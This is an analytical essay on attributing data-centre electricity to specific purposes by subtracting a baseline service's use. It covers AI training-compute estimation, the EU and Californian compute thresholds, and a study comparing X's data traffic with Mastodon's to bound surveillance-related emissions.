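# Attributing data-centre energy to purposes by baseline comparison, and whether the method can bound undisclosed AI training compute

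## What is measured, and what an outsider can see

Attributing a data centre's energy means dividing the electricity it used among the purposes it served. Typically, an outsider knows roughly how much electricity a company's data centre used last year and wants to know how much went to one purpose, such as training an unannounced AI model or recording what a social network's users do. The company could look this up, but the outsider has to infer it.

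Baseline comparison is one way to infer how much of a data centre's energy goes to a particular purpose. An analyst finds a service that does the same job for its users without that purpose, measures what it uses, and subtracts this from what the service under study uses. The difference is called the residual. Bonfils and Becker did this for the social network X, using the non-commercial network Mastodon as the counterpart. Interpreting a residual requires knowing which quantity was measured, and at what point between the power line and the chip.

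### From the power line to the chip

Power is the rate at which equipment uses energy, measured in watts. A machine that draws one kilowatt for an hour uses one kilowatt-hour (kWh) of energy, or 3.6 million joules. Large sites draw tens or hundreds of megawatts (MW, a million watts), and world energy totals are reported in terawatt-hours (TWh, a billion kWh).

Electricity enters at the site connection, where the utility meters it. Transformers and backup-power units convert it to the voltages the equipment needs and lose some of it as heat. Pumps, fans and chillers use another part, and lighting uses a little. The rest reaches the IT equipment, meaning servers, storage and network switches. In a server built for AI, accelerators use most of the electricity. These are usually graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that do many multiplications at once.

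The standard measure of a data centre's energy overhead is power usage effectiveness (PUE), the energy entering the site divided by the energy reaching the IT equipment. A site that draws a steady 50 MW, of which 40 MW reach the IT equipment, has a PUE of 50/40, or 1.25. Over a day it uses 1,200 MWh, of which 960 MWh go to the IT equipment and 240 MWh to cooling, conversion and lighting. An outsider who knows the total and the PUE can calculate the 960 MWh, but not how the IT equipment used it. PUE also counts the power drawn by idle servers as IT energy, so the day's overhead is more than 240 MWh if idle equipment is included. A company can even improve its PUE by leaving a hall of idle servers switched on.

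### Training, inference and two ways to count operations

Today's AI models are neural networks, which turn an input into an output by multiplying and adding with a very large set of numbers called parameters. Training sets these parameters. The computer runs a batch of examples through the network (a forward pass), compares the outputs with the right answers, works backward to find how much each parameter contributed to the error (a backward pass), and adjusts the parameters slightly. It then repeats these steps with the next batch. Inference is the use of a trained model, for instance to answer a question, and needs only forward passes.

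An operation is one arithmetic step, such as a multiplication or an addition. Most operations in AI work on floating-point numbers, the computer's version of decimals, so they are called floating-point operations, or FLOP. "Compute" is the total number of operations. FLOP per second is the rate of computation, just as power is the rate of energy use.

The annex to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) gives the two usual ways to estimate the compute of a training run. The first starts from the model. A forward pass takes about two floating-point operations (FLOP) per parameter for each token (a word or piece of a word), and a backward pass about four, so the total is roughly 6 × parameters × tokens. A model with 3.8 billion parameters, trained on 3.3 trillion tokens, would therefore take 7.5 × 10²² FLOP. The second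 starts from the hardware and multiplies the number of chips, the seconds of use, the peak speed and the utilisation, which is the share of peak speed that the chips achieve. One model in the annex took 370,000 GPU-hours on Nvidia's H100, a chip with a peak of 989 trillion operations per second. At an assumed 50% utilisation, the result is 6.5 × 10²³ FLOP. This estimate depends heavily on the assumed utilisation. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, reports that language-model training typically achieves between 20% and 60%, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data or for the result of an earlier step.

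Both methods are approximate. Erben and colleagues found that the two estimates differed by a factor of 1.4 on average across 23 models where both were possible. The European Commission accepts an error of 30% in what companies report.

Reported and estimated compute can also differ because chips execute more operations than a model's arithmetic requires. The most common reason is that developers save memory by discarding the intermediate results of the forward pass and recomputing them for the backward pass. If they discard all of them, each token needs an extra forward pass, which raises the total from six operations per parameter to eight, an increase of a third. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) counts executed operations, since each one uses energy whether or not the arithmetic required it. The European Commission lets companies leave out the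 recomputed ones. An accurate estimate from electricity use could therefore be a third higher than the figure an honest company reports.

The link from operations to electricity is simple to write down. Kimpson and colleagues put it as

P = r × F + P₀

where P is power, F is the number of operations executed per second, r is the energy per operation in joules, and P₀ is everything else: idle draw, cooling, moving data in and out. A meter outside the chips gives P alone. A high P may mean many operations, or expensive ones, or a hot day.

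### Why the law counts operations

Regulators became interested in training compute because they wanted to identify the most capable models before release. Models trained with more compute have generally performed better, and a developer can estimate the compute before training starts. Erben and colleagues add that compute tracks cost, so rules based on it fall on the richest developers, and that outsiders can in principle check it without seeing the model's design. But compute is only a rough guide to capability, because better methods keep lowering the amount needed for a given ability, and some techniques applied after the main training run improve a model a lot with little extra compute. The Commission itself calls training compute an "imperfect proxy", but the most appropriate one for now, according to Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*.

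Two legal thresholds for training compute are in force as of December 2026. Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP is presumed to have "high-impact capabilities", and its provider must notify the Commission, evaluate the model and report serious incidents. (A much lower figure, 10²³ FLOP, helps determine whether a model is general-purpose.) *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission's power to enforce these duties with fines took effect on 2 August 2026. California's threshold is ten times higher, at 10²⁶ integer or floating-point operations. Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains that this count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original training run.

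Illinois chose the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations (Skadden, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026), and New York amended its law so that its scope is largely the same as California's (Future of Privacy Forum, *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53*). Neither law takes effect before 1 January 2027 (DLA Piper, 2026). The threshold dates back to Executive Order 14110, a 2023 federal order that for a time required reports on models above 10²⁶ operations.

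Meta trained its Llama 3.1 405B model on 16,384 H100s. At 40% utilisation, a cluster of that size performs 10²⁵ FLOP in about 18 days and 10²⁶ in about six months. Training the model took around 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is above the European threshold of 10²⁵ and below the Californian threshold of 10²⁶.

Erben and colleagues suggest that a regulator could check a company's reported compute by working out hours of hardware use from the electricity a training run consumed. This requires an energy figure for the training run, but the site has a figure only for its total use.

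### Purpose is not on the meter

Attribution is a claim about what electricity was used for, which electricity meters do not record. More meters would not solve this, because the purpose assigned to a computation can depend on what happens to its output, possibly weeks after the electricity was used. For example, developers often have one model write text and then train another model on it. Generating the text is physically inference, using forward passes like those that produce a chatbot's answers. Yet if a developer generates 100 samples, keeps them private and trains on the best ten, the European Commission counts the compute for all 100 as training compute. If the text is publicly accessible, none of that compute needs to be counted. The chips do the same work and draw the same power in both cases.

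In such work, either training or inference can take the larger share of compute. By Erben and colleagues' figures, AlphaGo Zero, which learned Go by playing against itself, used about 5.4 × 10¹³ FLOP to generate each move and about 10¹¹ FLOP to learn from it. Counting only the forward and backward passes over the examples as training would miss more than 99% of the compute that made the system good at Go.

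People who agree on the facts still disagree about which computation counts as training. Erben and colleagues would count AlphaGo Zero's self-play, because the moves were useful mainly to the network learning from them. By the same test, they would exclude synthetic text that any developer could reuse, though they concede that the preamble to the AI Act lists synthetic data generation among the things that count. Even a perfect meter on every chip would not settle this disagreement. User tracking raises a similar problem, because a server can log who opened a post in the same step that delivers it, and the log may serve security, post ranking, advertising, or all three.

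Global estimates suggest that dividing data-centre electricity use by purpose is harder than estimating the total. *Data Centre Energy Use* (Kamiya and Coroamă, 2025) reviewed more than 100 publications and data from 60 of the largest operators, and put the electricity use of all data centres in 2023, excluding cryptocurrency, at 300–380 TWh. The studies it reviewed put AI's part at 10–50 TWh. The top of the AI range is five times the bottom, compared with about 1.3 times for the total, and AI is a much broader category than one company's unannounced training run.

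### Who sees what

A user of a service, or a researcher acting as one, can see how many bytes pass between their device and the company's servers, which servers are involved, and often which part of a page requested the data. This traffic does not show how much computation the servers do, because a large model can use a lot of computation to produce a one-line answer, and a training run need not send the user anything.

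The utility sees the load of the whole site, hourly or at finer intervals, but not how that load divides among the machines inside. The public usually sees less, often only a company's total for the year. Kamiya and Coroamă found that the four largest operators' company-wide electricity use rose from around 35 TWh in 2018 to over 110 TWh in 2023. They had to estimate how much of this went to data centres rather than to the companies' other activities, and put the share at about 80%.

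If a developer rents its machines, the cloud provider also sees how many accelerators the customer had, how fast the network connecting them was, and how long the customer had them. Erben and colleagues consider tens of thousands of accelerators on one fast network for a long period to be decent evidence of a large training run. It is weaker evidence of the run's size, since the customer may have used the machines for other things or left them idle. Several of the biggest AI developers own their data centres, where there is no separate provider to ask.

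Only the operator can see individual jobs, including which program ran on which chips, when, and who started it. It knows the purpose of each job because its own staff chose it. Its hardware records alone would not be enough to identify these purposes, because current tools do not report utilisation for each process when several share a GPU, and a count of operations made from chips and hours cannot show which technique the operations served. The declared workload is the computation the operator tells outsiders it ran, whether by choice or under disclosure rules. Undisclosed compute consists of operations that ran but are missing from that declaration.

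### "At least" and "no more than"

Because outsiders see so little, they can seldom work out an exact figure and have to settle for a bound. A lower bound is the least a quantity can be given the evidence, and an upper bound is the most it can be. A regulator needs a lower bound above the EU threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP to show that a company crossed it, and an upper bound below the threshold to show that the company didn't. If the evidence allows anything from 10²⁴ to 10²⁶ FLOP, the regulator can't show either.

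At the 50 MW site, the IT equipment received 960 MWh over the day, so training on those machines used at most 960 MWh. The same readings give a lower bound of zero, because the machines may have been serving users all day. To raise the lower bound, the outsider would need to know the most energy that everything other than training could have used.

Upper bounds are easier to obtain but easy to get wrong. Suppose an outsider knows only that a company had 16,384 H100s for one week. Running without pause at a peak 16-bit speed of 989 trillion operations per second each, the chips could have executed 9.8 × 10²⁴ operations, just short of the EU threshold. The company could still have crossed the threshold that week, for two reasons. First, the chips run about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers, and the European Commission counts every operation equally whatever its precision, so the true ceiling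 is nearly 2 × 10²⁵. Second, the threshold is cumulative. A model already trained with 9 × 10²⁴ operations before that week would have needed only another 10²⁴, which this cluster can execute in less than a day.

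## Comparing a commercial platform with a non-commercial one

In May 2026 Bonfils and Becker asked how much of computing's growing carbon footprint comes from surveillance capitalism, the business model in which a company collects data on people's behaviour and profits from predicting what they will do. They studied X, formerly Twitter, by comparing it with Mastodon, because X publishes no figure for its global emissions and outsiders cannot inspect its servers.

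Mastodon is free software for running a social network. Anyone can set up a Mastodon server, and the servers exchange posts, so a user of one can follow people on another. The core service, meaning the functions users come for, is much the same as on X: people write short posts, follow each other and scroll. But Mastodon has no investors to satisfy and sells no targeted advertising. Bonfils and Becker put the relation between the two platforms as

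X's resource use = Mastodon's resource use + corporate overhead

Corporate overhead is defined as the difference, so the equation holds whatever the measurements are. It is informative only if Mastodon's energy use is close to what X's core service needs and X's pursuit of profit explains the rest.

They argue that Mastodon is a suitable baseline because it has no commercial reason to track anyone, so its traffic should be enough to provide microblogging and little more. They think this baseline is, if anything, too high, because far more engineering effort has gone into X and Mastodon probably has inefficiencies that X does not. That would make the measured difference between the platforms too small, so they treat their figure for corporate overhead as an underestimate.

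Bonfils and Becker also define corporate overhead broadly. It includes tracking and business analytics, as well as the heavier images, video and interactive features that keep people on the site. They count these features because research links richer media to more engagement, and more engagement brings in more advertising revenue. This plausibly explains why a company would promote video, but it doesn't show that users would be just as well served without it, and video strongly affects the results.

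### What counts as enough

The idea behind the baseline is digital sufficiency, which Santarius, Bieser and colleagues (2022) define in *Digital sufficiency* as any strategy that aims to lower the absolute amount of energy and resources needed to make or use digital technology. Efficiency lowers only the amount per unit of service. A platform that compresses its videos better is more efficient, but its total energy use may not fall if it then shows twice as many. Under a sufficiency strategy, it would send fewer videos.

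Santarius and colleagues apply the idea to devices, software, users and the economy as a whole. Their recommendations for software come closest to the Mastodon baseline. They say programs should not transfer data that a service can do without, such as automatic reports of user behaviour. They also recommend switching off autoplay and sending video at the lowest resolution that suits its purpose. X is designed to play videos automatically and report user behaviour at regular intervals, so by this standard a good part of its traffic is unnecessary.

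Santarius and colleagues acknowledge that sufficiency depends on a judgement about what people need. Analysts cannot derive that judgement from traffic logs, so two of them with identical logs could disagree over whether a football clip belongs to the core service. Mastodon is not an equivalent service for someone who opens X mainly to watch such clips.

A small non-commercial service can use more energy per user than a large commercial one. *LOCO 2026 Lightning Talk Abstracts*, edited by Ezeani, Friday and colleagues (2026), includes James Coxon's description of the Mastodon server he runs on solar panels and a lead-acid battery. The whole system draws 9.4 watts, and in winter the main computer runs for only four and a half hours a day. But it has five regular users, so it uses between 32 and 45 watt-hours (Wh) per user per day. Coxon estimates that Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram,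 uses about 12 Wh per user per day across all its data centres. Subtracting Coxon's figure from Meta's would give a corporate overhead of between −20 and −33 Wh. The result is negative because Meta shares each server among many people while Coxon's sits idle most of the time, so it doesn't mean that a commercial business model saves energy.

Bonfils and Becker largely avoid this problem by comparing data traffic instead of energy, because a page takes about as many bytes to load from a server with five users as from one with five million. Extending the comparison to servers, which Bonfils and Becker suggest as future work, would bring the problem back.

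### Three scripted visits

A fair subtraction needs a functional unit, a fixed amount of service on which to compare the two systems. Bonfils and Becker defined theirs as "user journeys", fixed sequences of actions that a program carries out in a web browser. They used three, and ran each 100 times:

- **Main feed:** the program scrolls through the platform's main feed.
- **Posting:** the program opens the site, types a short test message at ten characters a second, publishes it and clicks on the result.
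- **TechCrunch feed:** the program scrolls for about five minutes through posts by TechCrunch, a technology news site.

The program was Playwright, which web developers normally use to test their own sites, and it controlled an ordinary Firefox browser. The researchers placed a proxy, a program that relays traffic in both directions, between the browser and the internet. Web traffic is encrypted, so someone watching the connection would see little beyond its size and destination, but the proxy could decrypt each message, save a copy and pass it on. This gave the researchers the address, cookies, size and time of every request and response.

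The TechCrunch journey gives the cleanest comparison because the posts are nearly the same on both platforms, though Mastodon showed slightly longer excerpts. On the main feeds, the content differs. X's algorithm picks what to show, and the amount of data varied widely between runs. Repeating the journey 100 times gives a steadier average, but the two feeds still carry different posts.

The table shows the data transferred per run. The totals for X and Mastodon follow from the overheads and percentages that Bonfils and Becker report.

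| Journey | X | Mastodon | Corporate overhead | User tracking overhead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main feed (6 min) | 136.8 MB | 19.1 MB | 117.66 MB (86.04% of X's traffic) | 2.27 MB (1.66%) |
| Posting | 13.6 MB | 6.8 MB | 6.77 MB (49.78%) | 0.15 MB (1.09%) |
| TechCrunch feed (6 min 38 s) | 19.8 MB | 8.9 MB | 10.92 MB (55.15%) | 1.32 MB (6.65%) |

X transferred about seven times as much data as Mastodon on the main feed, and about twice as much on the other journeys. Bonfils and Becker believe that short, autoplaying videos account for most of the gap on the main feed. The TechCrunch comparison, where the posts match, suggests that X transfers roughly twice as much data to show the same content.

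Publishing the test message, which is about 70 characters long, used 13.6 MB of data on X and 6.8 MB on Mastodon. Nearly all of that must have come from opening the website, which the program did afresh on every run. Someone who writes a post halfway through a session has already loaded the site, so these figures overstate the data that posting itself adds.

### Recognising tracking in the traffic

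User tracking overhead relies on classification rather than subtraction. Bonfils and Becker sorted X's traffic request by request according to what it appeared to do: run the site and its navigation, deliver users' content, or collect data about users. They put requests they couldn't place with confidence in a category called "other". They classified many requests by file type, counting images and videos as content, for instance, and page code as navigation.

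Tracking was harder to identify. Mastodon's developers document what each type of request is for, but the purpose of X's requests mostly has to be inferred. The best clue was that the browser sent data at regular intervals to an address on X's servers ending in "user_flow.json". Some of these messages contained "become_inactive", which appeared when the mouse had been still for a few moments. Others contained "impression", the advertising term for one display of an item on a screen. The researchers took these requests to be tracking.

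By this method, tracking made up 1.66% of X's traffic on the main feed, 1.09% when posting and 6.65% on the TechCrunch feed. The share is higher on the TechCrunch feed because the other traffic there is much lighter, not because X tracked readers more closely. The browser exchanged about 0.2 MB of tracking data per minute there, compared with nearly 0.4 MB on the main feed.

Recognised tracking makes up about 2% of corporate overhead on the main feed and 12% on the TechCrunch feed. The rest could be video, advertisements, heavier page code or tracking that the researchers did not recognise. The 86% figure is the share of X's traffic that goes on surveillance only under the broad definition, which also counts engaging media.

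Some requests also serve two purposes. A cookie can keep a user logged in and identify the same user to advertisers. Sending a video in small pieces as the viewer watches saves data when they stop early, and also lets the server measure how long they watched. Bonfils and Becker concede that they sorted requests by rules of thumb and that a more structured classification would strengthen the results. Such a classification would need regular revision, because X can reorganise its requests whenever it updates the site.

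### From megabytes to a year of emissions

To scale the results up to the whole platform, Bonfils and Becker used two figures that X had made public: 8 billion minutes of use a day and 500 million posts a day. For browsing they took the TechCrunch journey, because the main feed was too volatile. Its corporate overhead of 10.92 MB over 6 minutes 38 seconds comes to 0.001608 GB per minute. The rest is multiplication:

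- 0.001608 GB per minute × 8 billion minutes = 12.9 million GB a day
- 12.9 million GB × 0.0591 kWh per GB = 760,000 kWh a day
- 760,000 kWh × 445 g of CO₂e per kWh = 338 tonnes of CO₂e a day
- 338 tonnes × 365 days = about 123,500 tonnes a year

CO₂e, or carbon dioxide equivalent, expresses all greenhouse gases as the amount of carbon dioxide with the same warming effect. The world average is 445 g CO₂e per kilowatt-hour of electricity. The energy intensity coefficient of 0.0591 kWh/GB is the electricity assigned to each gigabyte of traffic. It comes from Istrate and colleagues and is the sum of 0.0414 for data centres and 0.0177 for the core network. Bonfils and Becker themselves consider a fixed rate per gigabyte suitable only for rough approximations.

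They treated posting the same way, multiplying 0.006612 GB by 500 million posts. They report 414 tonnes a year, which brings total corporate overhead to 123.9 kilotonnes. The posting figure appears to be an arithmetic error, because their formula and inputs give about 31,700 tonnes, which would make the total about 155 kilotonnes.

An error in this direction does not invalidate a lower bound, but the posting estimate has other weaknesses that make it too high. According to Social Media Today (2023), X's 500 million daily posts consisted of 100 million original posts, 100 million replies and 300 million quotes and reposts. The program measured the writing of an original post, including a fresh load of the site, whereas a repost takes a click or two. Counting only the 100 million original posts would reduce the 31,700 tonnes to about 6,300. The estimate probably also involves some double counting,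 since the 8 billion minutes presumably include the time people spend writing posts. The number of posts has also changed. Social Media Today (2026) cites about 350 million a day from the share prospectus that X's current owner, SpaceX, filed in May 2026.

Browsing contributes far more to the total, and its estimate depends on the figure of 8 billion minutes a day, which X published in March 2024 alongside other usage statistics. Social Media Today (2024) pointed out that these statistics did not quite agree, since 8 billion minutes shared among 250 million daily users is 32 minutes each, but X gave the average as 30. Two months earlier, X's owner, Elon Musk, had posted a much lower daily average of 360.7 billion seconds, or about 6 billion minutes (Fortune, 2024). Using that figure reduces the browsing estimate from 123 to 93 kilotonnes.

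Both figures may be right, because Musk's metric covered the iPhone and Android apps and the 8 billion may also have included people using web browsers. If so, people spent about three-quarters of their time on X in the apps. Bonfils and Becker measured only the website, and an app could well transfer a different amount of data for the same five minutes of scrolling.

The choice of journey makes a much bigger difference than any of this. If the main feed is the typical way to use X, the corporate overhead is 0.019156 GB per minute and the yearly total rises to 1.47 megatonnes, twelve times the TechCrunch figure. Bonfils and Becker offer this number conditionally. It assumes that the main feed is representative and that the extra data X's algorithm happens to serve counts as corporate overhead. The first assumption is plausible enough, since few people spend all their time on X reading one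 news site's posts.

But the larger number looks too high when converted back into electricity. The data-centre part of the coefficient implies about 6.3 million kWh a day for corporate overhead alone. That is 25 Wh for each of X's 250 million daily users, or about 12 Wh for each of its 550 million monthly users. Coxon's estimate for Meta was also about 12 Wh per user, but it covered everything Meta's data centres did. X may run its servers less efficiently than Meta, but it seems likelier that a rate averaged over all kinds of traffic overstates the energy needed to send video, which takes many bytes but relatively little computation per byte.

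Bonfils and Becker use the same steps for user tracking, starting from 0.000193 GB per minute of browsing and 0.000145 GB per post. They estimate 14.9 kilotonnes a year, nearly all of it from browsing. The posting calculation has the same apparent error, but correcting it adds only about 0.7 kilotonnes. They note that restricting tracking would cut emissions less than reducing corporate overhead, but might be politically easier because it would challenge the company's incentives less directly.

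### Why the researchers call these lower bounds

Bonfils and Becker wanted to show that the environmental impact of surveillance capitalism is not negligible, so they preferred to err on the low side. They think their estimate is low mainly because it counts only the transmission of data. It leaves out the energy X uses to store, copy and analyse the data it collects and to combine it with other data, as well as the energy used when companies buy and sell such data. They add that studies that add up individual observations tend to miss things.

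The method also uses the same browsing time for both platforms. Mastodon's designers are not trying to maximise engagement, so people who switched to it from X might well spend fewer minutes a day scrolling, and counting that reduction would widen the gap between the platforms. This, the generous baseline and the choice of the lighter TechCrunch journey are all reasons to expect an underestimate. However, the post count and possibly the energy coefficient bias the estimate upwards, and the study does not weigh these opposing effects against each other.

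Some gaps in the evidence could push the result in either direction. The scripts covered basic actions such as scrolling and posting, and nobody checked them against how people use the sites. The researchers also had no access to X's servers, so they relied on their general experience of software and IT infrastructure to infer what happens there. A researcher can install Mastodon in a laboratory, choose the number of users and measure the electricity directly. But the subtraction also needs a figure for X, and only X can measure its own servers.

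A company emissions report would have provided an outside check, but X publishes none for its global operations. Bonfils and Becker saw little prospect of other disclosures because X was privately held. Its ownership has since changed. The AI company xAI acquired X in March 2025, and SpaceX acquired xAI in February 2026, according to SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). SpaceX shares now trade on the Nasdaq exchange, and the company files public quarterly accounts, most recently its *Form 10-Q* (2026) for the three months to September. These are consolidated financial statements for a group that also builds rockets and runs satellites, so they are a poor substitute for an energy figure for X.

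X's AI systems are the largest omission. Bonfils and Becker state that their results do not include the computation behind Grok, the chatbot and family of models developed by xAI. This affects even the journeys they measured, because X now recommends posts with a Grok-based system. When the program scrolled the main feed, the proxy recorded the posts that arrived but could not record the computation that selected them.

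SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that SpaceX's AI computing capacity reached 1.4 gigawatts by mid-2026, up from 0.4 a year earlier. The corporate overhead that Bonfils and Becker derived from the TechCrunch feed corresponds to an average of about 22 megawatts in data centres, or less than 2% of that capacity. The two figures are not directly comparable, because capacity is not the same as use and SpaceX rents some of its machines to other companies. These rentals brought in $1.6 billion of the AI division's $2.56 billion revenue that quarter. Still, a proxy on a user's connection cannot detect whether any of the gigawatt SpaceX added that year was running.

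## When the difference from a baseline is a lower bound

Bonfils and Becker (2026), in *The Environmental Costs of Surveillance Capitalism*, call their estimate for X a lower bound. To see when a subtraction gives one, split a platform's total energy use, T, into three parts:

T = C + S + O

C is the energy that the core service uses. S is the energy for the purpose under study, such as tracking, and O is the energy for everything else, such as showing advertisements. The analyst has a figure for T but not for its parts, and uses the baseline's consumption, B, in place of C. If B is at least as large as C, the subtraction removes the whole core service and possibly more, so the residual can't be larger than S and O together:

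T − B ≤ S + O

The residual is therefore a lower bound on everything the platform does beyond its core service. To get a lower bound on tracking alone, the analyst must also subtract O_max, the most energy that everything else could have used:

S ≥ T − B − O_max

Suppose a platform uses 100 MWh a day and the baseline uses 60 MWh for the same service, so the residual is 40 MWh. If everything other than tracking and the core service (O) could use at most 30 MWh, tracking uses at least 10. If O could be as high as 45, the formula gives −5, so the analyst learns nothing about tracking. The analyst must use the highest possible value of O rather than a likely one. An analyst who guessed 20 MWh would report that tracking uses at least 20, but if O were really 30 and the core service used 60, tracking would use only 10.

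The residual is not an upper bound on tracking either. If the core service uses only 45 MWh, then S and O add up to 55 MWh, and tracking alone could use more than the 40 MWh residual. A generous baseline makes the lower bound safer, but it also includes some of the energy the analyst is looking for.

On X's TechCrunch feed, the residual was 10.92 MB of traffic, and Bonfils and Becker identified 1.32 MB of tracking by inspecting the requests. Subtraction would give a higher minimum for tracking only if they showed that all the other differences between the sites totalled less than 9.6 MB. They give no such maximum, so the residual is a lower bound on corporate overhead but doesn't raise the minimum for tracking above 1.32 MB.

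Even the bound on corporate overhead depends on several assumptions. Both services must deliver the same functional unit, and people must use them in the same way. The baseline must use at least as much energy as the platform's core service, and the platform's total energy use must equal the sum of its core service and overhead. Treating the result as the energy used for a particular purpose also assumes that everything in the residual serves that purpose.

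### The same service on both sides

In a 2023 essay published by the European Association for the Study of Science and Technology (EASST), Stefan Laser and colleagues described Mastodon as a practical drop-in replacement for commercial networks. But they noted that it had no quote posts or algorithmic feeds at the time, and that its response times were less consistent.

These differences matter if users care about them. Someone who opens X during an election to see what strangers are posting may want the algorithm to find those posts. Ranking is then part of the core service, but Mastodon uses no energy on an equivalent. Subtracting Mastodon's energy use from X's would therefore attribute the energy used for ranking to X's business model.

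A baseline with less spare capacity may use less electricity partly because it provides a less dependable service. A large network needs spare machines for sudden bursts of traffic, and these draw power even when idle. *Challenges in the Decentralised Web* (2019) followed Mastodon servers for 15 months, during which 21.3% went offline and never returned. Laser and colleagues point out that Twitter also had outages, in four different months of 2022.

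James Coxon's solar-powered Mastodon server, which Coxon describes in the abstracts edited by Ezeani and colleagues, is an extreme case. In winter it is online from 10:00 to 14:30. Coxon points out that this is longer than the average of 2 hours 20 minutes a day that adults spend on social media. But people also use social media outside those hours. Coxon often switches to an account on another Mastodon server when this one is off, so the winter figure of 32 Wh per user per day leaves out the energy the other server uses.

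The best answer to these objections is to choose a functional unit so narrow that both services clearly deliver it. Scrolling through TechCrunch's posts is a good choice because it involves neither ranking nor breaking news. The result then applies only to that activity. A narrow unit also helps less with server energy, because spare machines support every activity on the site at once.

The choice of unit can even reverse a comparison. People usually compare one AI answer with one search query. *The Thermodynamic Efficiency Inversion* (Duprat, 2026) instead compared AI answers with ad-supported web searches over whole tasks, which can include the pages a searcher opens after the search. This made the AI answers look better. Their advantage disappeared for simple questions that the search page answered without a click, and reasoning models used more energy than the searches.

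### A baseline that uses at least as much

Bonfils and Becker's argument that Mastodon is less efficiently engineered than X applies to things both platforms do, such as loading a page of posts. It doesn't apply to features that only X has, because Mastodon uses no energy on them.

They also mention GoToSocial and Snac2, two lighter programs that do much the same job as Mastodon. Either would probably give a larger residual, and an analyst who wants to know the least energy a social network needs might prefer them. But Mastodon is a safer baseline for a lower bound on the energy X uses beyond its core service, because that core service may well use more than either lighter program.

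A baseline can be so high that the bound becomes useless. Subtracting what Coxon's server uses per person per day in summer from Coxon's estimate for Meta gives −33 Wh. This is a valid lower bound on the energy Meta uses beyond its core service, but that energy cannot be negative anyway.

The result depends mostly on how many people share the equipment. If 19 people used Coxon's server instead of five, and it still drew 9.4 watts, each would account for just under 12 Wh a day, about the same as at Meta. With 200 users, each would account for 1.1 Wh and the residual would be about 11 Wh, even though Meta's tracking would be the same in both cases. To choose the right number of users, an analyst would need to know how much energy Meta's core service uses per person, which is the figure the baseline was supposed to replace.

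Besides Coxon, hardly anyone has published measurements of a Mastodon server's electricity use. Laser and colleagues wanted to know whether Twitter's advertising and machine learning used more energy than its large data centres saved through efficiency. They found no energy figures for Twitter and wrote that they could "only assume" the answer was yes. They had no measurements of Mastodon either, and planned to collect some by running solar-powered servers in Canada and Germany.

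Mastodon also does work that a centralised platform can avoid. *Challenges in the Decentralised Web* explains that when someone follows an account on another server, the two servers have to set up a subscription. The follower's server then stores its own copy of each new post, so a post by someone with followers on 200 other servers is stored on all of them. X also copies data between machines, but it can choose how many copies to make. If an analyst metered every Mastodon server involved, this duplication would raise the baseline and shrink the residual, so the lower bound would be weaker but still valid.

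Metering only one server could invalidate the lower bound. The TechCrunch account that Bonfils and Becker viewed through Mastodon is actually on Threads, Meta's commercial network, which exchanges posts with Mastodon servers. A meter on the Mastodon server alone would miss the electricity Threads used to receive, store and send the posts, while X's total would include the electricity for equivalent work. The baseline could then be lower than the electricity used by X's core service. Bonfils and Becker's traffic figures don't have this problem, because the copies pass directly between servers and never reach the browser.

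### Whether the parts add up

The equation T = C + S + O assumes that each activity uses the same energy whether or not the others are running. Real servers don't behave this way, because they draw a lot of power just by being switched on. Suppose a server draws 60 watts when idle, another 20 to deliver posts and another 10 to track readers. Delivering posts alone would take 80 watts and tracking alone would take 70, which adds up to 150, but doing both takes only 90.

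If the baseline is the same server without tracking, subtraction gives 90 − 80 = 10 watts. The company would save that much power if it stopped tracking and kept everything else. Any method that shared out the 60 idle watts would assign more than 10 watts to tracking, so 10 watts is still a lower bound when idle power is left out.

Other interactions can make the residual too large. A tracking script may slow down a web page so that the browser works harder to display the posts. Removing the script would also remove this extra work, so the residual includes it even though the script itself didn't do it. The extra work should count towards an estimate of the energy a ban on tracking would save, but not towards an estimate of the computation involved in the tracking itself.

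Tracking can also reduce other work. If a platform knows which video a person is likely to watch next, it may avoid loading five others. Switching tracking off would then save less energy than the tracking jobs use, so the residual would be a lower bound on their energy use.

### Whether people use both alike

Bonfils and Becker's comparison uses the same browsing time for both platforms, which is cautious if people would spend less time on Mastodon. Suppose someone spends 30 minutes a day on X but would spend 20 on Mastodon. In the extra ten minutes, X's servers deliver ordinary posts, which is part of the core service, but the person might not have spent that time on X without the features designed to hold their attention.

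Comparing equal times counts those ten minutes of ordinary service as core. But people might also spend longer on Mastodon, since it can take a while to find something interesting in a chronological feed. Comparing whole days would then give a smaller residual than comparing equal times.

The best reply is that, for estimating X's actual energy use, the script only needs to represent what people do on X, and the baseline can follow the same script. How long they would stay on Mastodon matters for estimating how much energy the world would save if they moved, which is a different question. A script that scrolls steadily for five minutes still poorly represents someone who checks X for a few seconds at a time, because opening the site accounts for so much of the traffic.

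### What the residual is for

Short, autoplaying videos are the clearest example of a difference whose purpose is disputable. Bonfils and Becker count them as corporate overhead. If they are part of the core service instead, X's core service uses far more energy than Mastodon, so the baseline is too small and the residual overstates the corporate overhead.

This disagreement doesn't affect a lower bound on tracking, because the analyst subtracts the same number of megabytes whether they add the videos to the baseline as part of the core service or include them in O_max as an extra. Estimating a single purpose requires less agreement about what users need than estimating everything unnecessary, but much more information about how the platform works.

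In the traffic figures, the residual is only loosely related to tracking. The residual on X's main feed was nearly eleven times as large as on the TechCrunch feed, but recognised tracking was only 1.7 times as large. An analyst who used the residual to measure surveillance would conclude that X watched people far more closely on the main feed, although video probably accounted for most of the difference.

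Some of the residual may also serve no purpose. Large companies accumulate old code and oversized images like everyone else, and loading the same library twice on a page does not serve advertisers. Bonfils and Becker's broad definition counts such waste as corporate overhead because it is traffic beyond the baseline, but attributing it to the pursuit of profit requires further evidence.

### The webmail comparison

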